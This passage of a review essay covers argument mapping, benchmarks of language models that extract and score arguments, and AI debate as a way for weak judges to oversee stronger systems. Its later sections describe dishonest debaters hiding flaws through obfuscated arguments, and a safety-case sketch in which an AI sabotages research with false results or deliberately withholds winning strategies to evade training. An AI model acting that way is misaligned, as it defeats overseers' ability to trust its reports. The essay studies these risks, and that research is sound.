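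A trial of ConsiderIt gives Alexander some support. During an American state election, librarians checked claims in the site's voter guide whenever a user asked. According to King, users requested checks on 14.2% of the claims. Only half of those were claims of fact, and the others concerned principles or couldn't be verified for other reasons. So only about 7% of all the claims were both questioned and checkable. This figure leaves out false claims that no reader doubted. Alexander's point is also weaker outside public controversy, as the fallacies in industrial safety cases and the fire risk on the Nimrod show.

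Joyce replies that a proper map contains this tangle of further questions. Each question about lockdowns (how much damage, compared with what) gets its own place, with its own evidence and objections. Her organisation's maps have more than 20 kinds of link, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable", and can include calculations. She compares Alexander's circles to a stick figure and her maps to a medical scan.

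She also disagrees with him about who the users are. She sees a map as a reference work for people outside the dispute, such as a city councillor who has to vote tomorrow and hasn't read the research, and never intended it for people fighting on social media. This answers his argument about recruitment, because a reference work doesn't need to attract readers in opposing pairs.

Joyce agrees with Alexander that no app will settle quarrels on Twitter, that the crux of a debate is usually how to weigh different kinds of evidence, and that a map won't persuade anyone who doesn't want to change their mind. They disagree about whether a map helps someone who sincerely wants to understand a hard question. Alexander thinks it might help people with poor working memory but would make things more complicated for everyone else. Joyce answers that nobody can hold an argument with a thousand parts in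 their head, which is why people write things down.

Each of them is partly right about weighing evidence. Suppose two councillors accept every box on the map of the bridge dispute, but one trusts the instruments and the other is more impressed that the bridge has stood for 80 years. They could enter their own probabilities into Joyce's software and get different answers. They would then know that they disagree about how far to trust instruments, and could stop arguing about whether there was a second reading. The map wouldn't show whose weights were better.

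Neither writer offers a test of whether maps improve understanding. Joyce lists people who have come to her organisation for help, including a mediator working with cities on ballot decisions, a senator, a think tank and OpenAI's policy team. That is evidence of demand for careful research, but she also writes, "We were never trying to sell the argument maps", and describes turning them into reports, decision models or whatever form the client prefers. The map then serves as a record that someone could check. A councillor who doubts one line of a report could trace it through the map to the inspection, but she could do much the same with good footnotes. To show that the map is worth the effort, somebody would have to compare the two and count the errors that readers find.

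### Wikipedia and r/changemyview

Joyce's best example of a successful reference work is Wikipedia, which volunteers wrote, even on contested subjects, without anyone paying for 8,000 hours of work at a time. She concedes that it isn't an argument map. Unlike a map, a Wikipedia article is useful before it is finished. Three sentences on a bridge may tell a reader when it opened and how long it is, but a third of an argument map may omit the one objection that matters without the reader knowing.

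Alexander's closest example of a success is r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. He calls it just a community of people trying to argue, with no mechanical change to the format. That is nearly right, since participants write ordinary comments in ordinary threads, but a poster can also award a mark called a delta to a reply that changed their view. Recording an argument there takes almost no extra work, opponents come from a site that millions of people already visit, and good arguers get a visible reward.

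On Wikipedia, too, editors argue in plain prose, on discussion pages that, as Klein notes, work like any forum. They put up with this, probably because an article can have only one wording at a time, and anyone who drops out of the argument leaves the wording to others.

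## Can language models build and score argument maps?

The Society Library spent roughly 8,000 hours mapping one dispute over a nuclear power plant, and the map was still unfinished when the money ran out. A language model can draft a map of a short text in seconds, so labour may no longer be the main obstacle to mapping. The draft is useful only if the model does several jobs well:

1. find the claims in the text
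2. decide which claims support or attack which others
3. supply premises that the writer left unstated
4. merge claims that make the same point
5. score how strong each argument is

Models are better at some of these tasks than others. Their work can also be hard to judge, because one text can have more than one correct map.

### One paragraph, two maps

Suppose a councillor writes: "We shouldn't replace the bridge this year. A weight limit would keep it safe until next year. The school roof is leaking, and we can't pay for both jobs."

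One mapper might draw the weight limit as one reason for waiting, and the leaking roof together with the shortage of money as a second, independent reason. Another might point out that nobody postpones a job merely because it is safe to do so, and conclude that the councillor mentions the weight limit to answer an objection she expects, that waiting would be dangerous. This mapper adds the objection in square brackets as an attack on the conclusion and puts the weight limit beneath it as a rebuttal. The leaking roof and the shortage of money then form the only reason for waiting.

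Both maps fit the councillor's words, but evidence that lorry drivers ignore weight limits would affect them differently. On the first map, the conclusion would lose one of its two reasons but keep the one about the school. On the second, the objection about danger would go unanswered and might well outweigh the reason about the school. The councillor could say which she meant, but a model that has only the text can't ask her. Scoring its map against one expert's version would also mark it down for choosing the other reading.

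### What models score on each job

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. None is a 2026 frontier model, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

GPT-4.1 did best overall, and Llama-3.3-70B was the best open-weight model. Both did best when the prompt included four solved examples:

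| Skill | Example of a task | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Find premises; tell attack from support | 0.597 | 0.527 |
| Perspective | Match an argument to a key point | 0.664 | 0.620 |
| Quality | Pick the better of two arguments | 0.477 | 0.418 |
| Reasoning | Spot fallacies; choose the right warrant | 0.560 | 0.526 |
| Generation | Write a missing warrant or a counterargument | 0.865 | 0.844 |

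The first four rows are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical labelling task has about three possible answers, so random guessing would score around 0.3.

The generation scores look much better because, unlike the other scores, they measure how similar the model's text is to a reference answer. The lowest for any model was 0.789. "The town should replace a cracked bridge" and "The town shouldn't replace a cracked bridge" would probably get a high similarity score, although one of them is the wrong premise. Ajjour and colleagues acknowledge that judging generated arguments reliably requires human judges. Without the generation row, GPT-4.1's average falls from 0.633 to about 0.57.

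Language models can have trouble finding claims in text. In one task, models had to mark the stretches of online text that belong to an argument. GPT-4.1 scored 0.212, and the best open-weight model reached only 0.270 after training on the task. A stretch counts only if it exactly matches the one a person marked, so a model gets no credit for a stretch with one extra word, even though a reader of the finished map might not notice the difference.

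Ajjour and colleagues conclude that quality assessment is the hardest skill for models. It also improved least with model size. When the prompt contained no examples, the larger versions of the models scored at most 0.062 higher than the smaller ones, and the larger Mistral did slightly worse. But one of the tasks uses arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues scored in 2017, when the three annotators gave the same overall score less than half the time, and a model can't reliably match labels that the annotators disagreed on.

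### Ranking arguments by comparing them in pairs

People find it easier to choose the better of two arguments than to score each one. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested whether models' choices match people's. They used 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics from an online debate portal. Crowdworkers had already compared 13,952 pairs of these arguments, judging which was better, or whether they tied, on logic, rhetoric and how well they helped resolve the disagreement.

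Twelve open-weight models with between 7 and 104 billion parameters, none newer than early 2025, judged the same pairs three times each. The researchers took the majority answer and converted the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each argument a strength γ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best match all the choices, so it can rank two arguments that nobody compared directly.

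The best model, Llama-70B given three solved examples, gave the same answer as the crowdworker for 52.93% of pairs. Always answering that the first argument was better would have matched 46.87%, and answering at random would have matched 35.83%. The model did somewhat better at ranking arguments. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.477 with people's, compared with 0.121 for always choosing the first argument.

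Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 and call the agreement moderate. Kappa should be about 0 for random answers, but their table lists 0.286 for random answers and 0.427 for the fixed answer. Their kappa isn't on the usual scale, so it isn't comparable to the 0.75 that two researchers reached when they compared versions of Kialo claims. If Llama-70B gave each of the three answers about as often as the crowdworkers did, an ordinary kappa would be about 0.2.

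The 53% figure is hard to interpret because only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would agree. Llama-70B would be nearly as good as a person if two crowdworkers agreed on 55% of pairs, but far worse if they agreed on 80%. Earlier studies of argument quality found weak to moderate agreement among people, which makes the lower figure plausible, but those studies asked different questions.

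The models agreed with each other much more than with the crowdworkers. Llama-70B's ranking correlated at 0.82 with that of Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different company, but neither model's ranking correlated with the crowdworkers' at more than 0.48. Noise in the crowdworkers' choices could explain some of this gap. The two models may also share a bias, for instance towards confident wording. Ocampo and colleagues suggest that combining several models might work better than using one. That would help if the models make different mistakes, but it can't remove a shared bias, just as more votes on Kialo can't remove the bias of a one-sided audience.

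Two other results are reasons for caution about using a model as a judge. Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B tended to choose whichever argument came second, and their rankings had almost no relation to people's. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal this bias. A model's consistency is also no evidence that its answers are good. Mistral-7B gave identical answers in all three runs on every pair, but without examples in the prompt it matched the crowdworkers on only 27% of pairs, fewer than random answers would.

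### How Argumentative LLMs reach an answer

If a model's overall judgement of an argument is unreliable, one could ask it only for the parts and combine them with a fixed rule. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues at Imperial College London built such a system, ArgLLM, to decide whether claims are true (*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, 2024).

The model first writes an argument for the claim and one against it. It can then write arguments for and against each of those, which makes the tree two layers deep. Next, the model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how strong it is in itself. From then on the model has no say, because a graded acceptance rule works up from the bottom of the tree. An argument with nothing beneath it keeps its base score. For any other argument, with supporters of strength s₁, s₂, … and attackers of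 strength a₁, a₂, …, the rule computes

support = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

attack = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

If support is larger, an argument with base score b ends up at

b + (1 − b) × (support − attack)

and if attack is larger, it ends up at

b − b × (attack − support)

The system answers "true" if the claim at the top reaches 0.5. Freedman and colleagues chose this threshold without tuning it.

One ArgLLM example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model Mixtral answered "false" both when asked directly and when told to reason step by step. As part of ArgLLM, it wrote a supporting argument that Kepler's works were once controversial and scored it 0.85, and it scored the attacking argument 0.70. The rule gave the claim 0.75, so the system answered "true".

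The arguments contribute little to this result. Their scores differ by only 0.15, so under the rule the claim must have started at about 0.7 to finish at 0.75. From a neutral start of 0.5 it would have reached only 0.575. The arguments are also poor. A book can be controversial without being banned, and the opposing argument opens with "Without access to precise historical records", which is a reason to doubt any answer. The rule doesn't account for either problem because it uses only the scores.

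The rule also depends on how the model draws the map, as the councillor's paragraph shows. Let the conclusion that the town should wait start at 0.5, the school have a strength of 0.6, and the objection that waiting is dangerous a base score of 0.9. The conclusion's final strength depends on how much force the weight limit has:

| Strength of the weight limit | Weight limit as an independent reason | Weight limit as a rebuttal |
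|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Both maps favour waiting when the weight limit is strong. After somebody shows that drivers ignore the limit, one map still strongly favours waiting and the other favours replacing the bridge, although both calculations are correct.

Merging duplicates matters for a similar reason. The formula for support treats reasons as independent, so a reason of strength 0.6 counts as 0.84 if the model writes it twice in different words. Ten objections of strength 0.2 combine into an attack of strength 0.89, so many weak variations on one objection can defeat a sound claim under this graded rule too.

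Freedman and colleagues emphasise that the map is a faithful explanation, since the answer is calculated from the boxes and scores by arithmetic that anyone can repeat. A model's prose explanation, by contrast, may give reasons that didn't produce its answer. However, the map still doesn't show why the model gave Kepler's supporter 0.85, and most of the judgement is in such scores.

The other advantage is that people can contest the answer. Someone who thinks an argument's score is too high can lower it or add an objection, and the effect on the claim is predictable, whereas telling a chatbot that it is wrong may or may not change its reply. This helps people who have found a mistake, but people who are mistaken can change the answer just as easily.

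### Accuracy against ordinary prompting

Freedman and colleagues compared four versions of their system, ArgLLM, with two kinds of direct question and with step-by-step prompting. They adapted the claims from three question sets on common misconceptions, multi-step general knowledge and medicine. ArgLLM's performance was "comparable to the baselines", so its main benefit was the explanation it provided.

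*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) later tested ArgLLM on six collections of debates with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and got less favourable results. The paper also introduces a variant, Qnt-Arg, which has the model write arguments from each speaker's point of view. Qnt-Arg takes its starting score for the claim from a separate "decision model", which returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of text.

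| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.64% |
| ArgLLM, one layer | 65.69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, asked directly | 74.38% |
| Decision model, asked directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.41% |

ArgLLM scored about nine points lower than asking the model directly, and adding a second layer of arguments didn't help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ArgLLM, which was designed for short claims. In these tasks the answer depends on a transcript with several speakers, but ArgLLM uses general-purpose prompts to generate arguments for and against without regard to who said what. Han and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing better.

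Most of Qnt-Arg's accuracy seems to come from its starting score. The decision model alone comes within 1.4 points of Qnt-Arg's accuracy, which falls if the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 instead. On Supreme Court cases, a majority vote over five direct answers was more accurate than Qnt-Arg (83.6% against 81%). The map may improve on a model's direct answer, but only slightly.

The tasks are a larger limitation for checking reasoning. The systems had to predict who won a debate, whether a reply changed the original poster's mind, which side gained more of the audience, how the court ruled, and what Wikipedia editors decided to do with an article. The recorded answer to each question is what people decided, so a system could be scored as correct for predicting that an audience will fall for a bad argument.

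Fact-checking comes closer to testing truth. Han and colleagues' method, Qlt-Arg, treats each retrieved piece of evidence as an argument and scores its credibility. If two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. Attacks therefore never run in a circle, so all of Dung's rules would accept the same evidence. The researchers use the grounded rule. If a newspaper reports that a bridge closed in May but the council's more credible log gives June, the method rejects the newspaper's date unless a still more credible source contradicts the log.

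A language model receives the question, the evidence and the rule's verdicts, and then decides the answer itself. A version that filters the evidence with the grounded rule beat ordinary answering from the same evidence in all six settings, and reached 87.5% on one dataset. On a third dataset, CONFACT, Qlt-Arg did better without the filter. ArgRAG, an older method in which the rule computes the verdict directly, did worse than ordinary answering on some of the datasets. These results suggest that a formal rule is more useful for sorting evidence than for replacing the model's final judgement. However, a source wrongly scored as more credible will defeat a better one every time.

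Researchers have since extended the original design. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) is an interactive version. For the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, it draws seven boxes: the claim, one argument for it and one against it, and one argument for and one against each of those. Because the shape is fixed, a claim with ten good reasons and one weak objection gets the same tree as an evenly balanced claim, so the verdict depends entirely on the scores. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains the parts that write and score arguments, and allows the answer "uncertain" as well as "true" and "false". That would suit the Kepler example, where neither argument settles the question.

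### Models in public discussions

Tools for public discussion use models more modestly, to organise what people say. The latest version of BCause, De Liddo and colleagues' discussion platform, can take in a meeting transcript. They trained a model to label parts of the transcript as issues, positions or arguments. A human curator then reviews the labels, corrects them where necessary, and confirms where each piece should go in the online discussion. People who came to the meeting don't have to learn the notation or find the right box for their comments, which removes the "cognitive leap" that De Liddo blamed for keeping people away from mapping tools.

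BCause also groups similar arguments, and a language model then names each group and drafts a policy recommendation from it. Users can choose to see from two to eight groups. This is sensible because whether two arguments make the same point depends on the question being asked. "Put a weight limit on the bridge" and "repair the bridge" belong together if the council is deciding whether to replace the bridge, but not if it is choosing what to do instead. A policymaker who reads only the recommendations may not realise that a different number of groups would have produced different ones, though each recommendation links back to the transcript passages it came from.

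Another tool from the same group, DemocraticReflection, collects audience reactions during live events. At a Brussels panel on AI regulation with an audience of 25, viewers tapped cards on their phones to show their reactions. When a speaker discussed the AI Liability Directive, many chose "It will not work". The software compares such reactions with the transcript and drafts questions for the moderator, who decides whether to ask them. It can show that the audience is sceptical, but not whether the scepticism is justified.

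Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that adds arguments a group hasn't raised, which neither of these tools is designed to do. In two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with a prepared list of arguments. The bot picked a missing one at random and posted it as a question, such as "Have you considered reliability?", with a short explanation.

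In the first experiment, groups mentioned an average of 14.7 different arguments without the bot and 16.2 with it. In the second, they mentioned 15.4 without it and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on how the researchers labelled the bot. Disclosing that it was an AI made no significant difference. The bot had the largest effect when it appeared as a moderator, and in the second experiment it had no significant effect when it appeared as an ordinary participant.

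These gains are smaller than the three arguments the bot posted in each discussion. Vuk and colleagues counted an argument if a participant mentioned it, even in reply to the bot, so such replies may account for some of the increase. They also counted only arguments on the prepared list, from which the bot took its own, so participants' ideas that weren't on the list added nothing to the score. They did not measure whether anyone reached a better view of AI in healthcare.

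Participants reported seeing more new arguments when the bot was present. But in the second experiment they felt they had less opportunity to take part, and most groups with the bot rated the discussion as less representative of different perspectives. The bot did not affect how evenly people contributed.

Vuk and colleagues compiled the list by surveying 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society, and two of the researchers sorted the answers into distinct arguments. The model had to identify which of these arguments the group hadn't mentioned, a task similar to merging duplicates. The bot is a good way to introduce people to known arguments they haven't heard. A council could use it to bring up the option of repairing the bridge if one of its experts had already thought of repair.

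### Who checks a map that a model drew?

A program can check the form of a map. Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has worked on training language models to write maps in Argdown, a plain-text notation that software can turn into a diagram. A program can reject a map that breaks the notation's rules and have the model try again, much as the proof assistant Lean rejects a faulty proof. This check doesn't test whether the map represents the text accurately. Both maps of the councillor's paragraph would pass, as would a map that leaves out the school or misrepresents the councillor as wanting to replace the bridge.

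Catching those errors requires comparing the map with the text. Another model could do this and would probably notice a missing school, but it would be a weaker check on subtler judgements if Llama and Qwen agree closely because they share a leaning. BCause gives the job to a person, and its transcript viewer helps by colouring the passages that the model treated as claims and premises. A curator can skim the uncoloured passages for anything the model ignored, which the finished map would not show. She may still find it harder to question a tidy draft than to draw her own map. Whoever runs the system could measure this by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many she finds.

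Checking also takes time. The Society Library's map had 5,862 items. If a person needed five minutes to compare each with its source, she would need about 490 hours, or about three months of full-time work. That is much less than the original 8,000 hours. She would then know whether the map fairly represents what people said about the power plant, but she would still have to judge for herself whose argument was better, because the models' scores are no substitute for her own judgement.

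## What does this record imply for checking open-ended AI arguments?

A person may need months to check a map of a long dispute against its sources, even if a language model draws the map. They could finish much sooner if someone showed them the one step that decides the dispute. AI debate is a method for finding that step. Two AI systems defend their answers to a question, and a judge, usually weaker than either of them, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to grade directly.

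Both systems first state an answer, which may be the same one, since neither has to lie. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

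### One path through the map

Suppose the council asks two AI systems what to do about the bridge. Alice, as Irving and colleagues call the first debater, says to replace it, and Bob says to repair it. Alice replies that a repair wouldn't hold because the main girder has cracked. Bob says the inspection report describes cracks in the railing. Alice says page 14 of the report names the girder. The judge can check page 14 even if she knows nothing about bridges.

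The debate stops when the losing side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Her feeling sure isn't enough, since she might have felt sure of Bob's answer a moment earlier.

A full map would also have boxes for the buses, the school and the second instrument. The debaters skip them because each side picks the line of argument most likely to win. If Bob had a stronger objection than the one about the railing, he should have used it, so his defeat is some evidence that he had nothing better. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The best move depends on every possible continuation, but someone who knows only the rules can watch two strong players finish a game and see who scored more.

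Debate also gives somebody a reason to look for what a map leaves out. The council doesn't mention repair in any of its four arguments, but Bob can win the debate by proposing it.

To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing a single flaw, even if the opponent made several other points. American college debaters follow nearly the opposite custom and treat an unanswered argument as conceded. The single-flaw rule works poorly when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because losing one piece hardly matters. For such cases, Irving and colleagues would have debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated.

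Debaters can narrow down a long argument by repeatedly halving it. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169, and correctly says that 95 of them are below 500. This implies that the upper half contains 74, one too many, so Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it the same way. After about ten rounds she is left claiming that one particular number, say 961, is prime, and the judge can check that 961 is 31 × 31.

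Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy because real debaters have limited computing power and real judges make mistakes.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can win the game about primes only if he knows which half contains the false count. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from knowing where the error is. They had run debates on physics questions with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could be vague or change what they claimed to have meant by an earlier statement, and Barnes and Christiano found rules against most such tricks. Under one rule for AI debates, a debater can question a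 copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since, and show the judge any contradiction.

They found no rule that prevents obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has so many plausible steps that neither debater can locate its flaw, even if both know there is one. Their simplest example concerns a number so large that nobody can factor it. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. Alice claims that it is, because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but Bob can't say which without finding a factor. He still has to guess which part of the range contains one, however many times Alice splits it.

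In ordinary subjects, a dishonest debater can pick a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. Someone defending an unsafe bridge might say that its steel passed its tests at the mill, without needing to know whether it did. She then defends that subclaim in the same way, and eventually has a long argument containing an error that she couldn't find herself. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

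Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, and the judge has time to check 20. If nobody can tell her where to look, she has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. She would have to check 500 steps to have a 50% chance.

More time wouldn't be enough to save a human judge. If she wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, she will pass a fully sound 1,000-step argument with probability

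0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 times in 100,000. She would reject nearly every long argument, good or bad. If she checked only 20 steps, she would pass the sound argument 82% of the time and the flawed one 80% of the time, even if she always recognised the flaw when she saw it. A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have this problem, because it tests every step and doesn't reject sound ones by mistake.

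Some long arguments are still checkable because they don't depend on every step. If a conclusion fails only when at least 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong, checking 20 random steps of a bad argument will find an error about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only arguments that are robust in this way or small enough to search. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

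They also point out that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that doesn't match the reasoning that led to its answer.

### Asking the doubter for odds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the question into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. This repeats until a human judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses them if she was wrong. In the rounds before the last, Bob's error is the difference between his earlier estimate for a claim and the one his new estimates imply.

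Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says Bob's figure is too low. If the judge rules on it immediately, she has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 90, so her average gain is zero. It would also be zero if she said the figure was too high. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim himself and would usually have lost.

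Bob can give each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and still be certain that the whole argument is wrong, because he also states how the subclaims depend on each other, and here he can say that exactly one of them is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. The first is that for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, even one with obfuscated arguments, there is a Bob with moderately more computing power who can keep her average winnings close to what her correct answers alone would earn.

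The second result is that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, but it needs two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subquestion that her argument raises, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims produce only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

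where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all of ten subclaims, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%.

This number largely determines how many debates are needed before training starts to reward honesty, which is on the order of ρ raised to the power of the number of levels in the argument. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. The method therefore helps least with arguments in which every step has to hold, such as mathematical proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might leave those parts to Lean. An honest argument that isn't stable loses. That error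 is safer than accepting a bad argument, but a council whose good arguments kept losing would learn little from the debates.

The proof also leaves practical questions open. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him uses the correct answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him some other way. The bound on the computation he needs grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim that Alice can offer at once. The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so it doesn't show that the judge will be right in any particular debate. An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem that three of the researchers later found and fixed.

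### A safety case with blank boxes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a company would have to show before relying on this kind of training. Their imagined system does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, sends back something like a research paper, and the operators then reset the data centre. The main risk is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The safety case, which they drew in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, has four main claims:

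1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system won't become much less honest in use, because the debate training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The first claim could be false if the system deliberately avoided certain winning strategies so that training couldn't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it didn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. They think it is the main way the first claim could fail, but call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box blank.

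The second claim needs judges without large systematic errors and questions with stable arguments. The box for evidence of stability is also blank. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case from the sketch, though they hope further research will change this.

Unlike the Nimrod safety case, the sketch shows its unfinished parts as blank boxes, but these mark only the gaps that Buhl and colleagues thought of.

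Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI alignment mostly justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas older industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This objection only partly applies to this sketch, which covers continued training and checks while the system is in use. But its argument does work towards the conclusion that the system is safe, which is the approach Haddon-Cave criticised.

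### Does debate make judges more accurate?

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues hid a picture of a handwritten digit from the judge, a small image-recognition program. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, named different digits and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge recognised the digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels, but sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance.

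The debaters in this game could see something the judge couldn't. Researchers later recreated this with language models by having judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read and quote from. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped these judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden, and the gains were smaller. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarizes the evidence from that period as showing that, without hidden information, debate didn't significantly beat simply asking the weak judge. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from the debaters supplying evidence rather than from the judge checking arguments better.

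Many of these studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the researchers make it defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in the 2023 and 2024 experiments were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But consultancy is a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A better test is whether judges are more accurate after a debate than before it.

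Two recent studies measured this. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several AI models on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides for three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the subject.

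| Judges | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, science and technology | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people in both studies, and consultancy didn't. With consultancy, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% on the COVID-19 claims and from 51.3% to 48.8% in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. However, the percentages imply that only 92 people judged the debates in that experiment, and that 38 were right before and 53 after. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but coin tosses would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time.

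The AI judges had mixed results. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the drop for Gemma, a much smaller model, is too large to be chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. The results may be weak because the larger models already knew most of the answers. A judge that starts out 85% accurate has more room to get worse than to improve in a debate where one side has to argue for a falsehood as well as it can, which the original proposal does not require.

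Carro and colleagues also tested juries. Majority votes by human judges were 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after it. Letting people discuss the debate first didn't improve accuracy further. AI juries didn't become significantly more accurate, and seven judges did no better than three. In panels made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models, so judges' shared leanings matter here, as they do for votes on Kialo.

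### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither side has to lie, and nothing is hidden from the judge. The paper compares this setup with one in which the first model defends its solution alone.

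Elasky and colleagues tried five pairs of models. In three, the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge stopped accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. They attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says, for example by working through an input on which the critic says the program fails. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judges did less checking once there was a critic and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions also always held or failed together in these experiments.

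Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent objection may be enough when the judge can check it.

### Training a model to win

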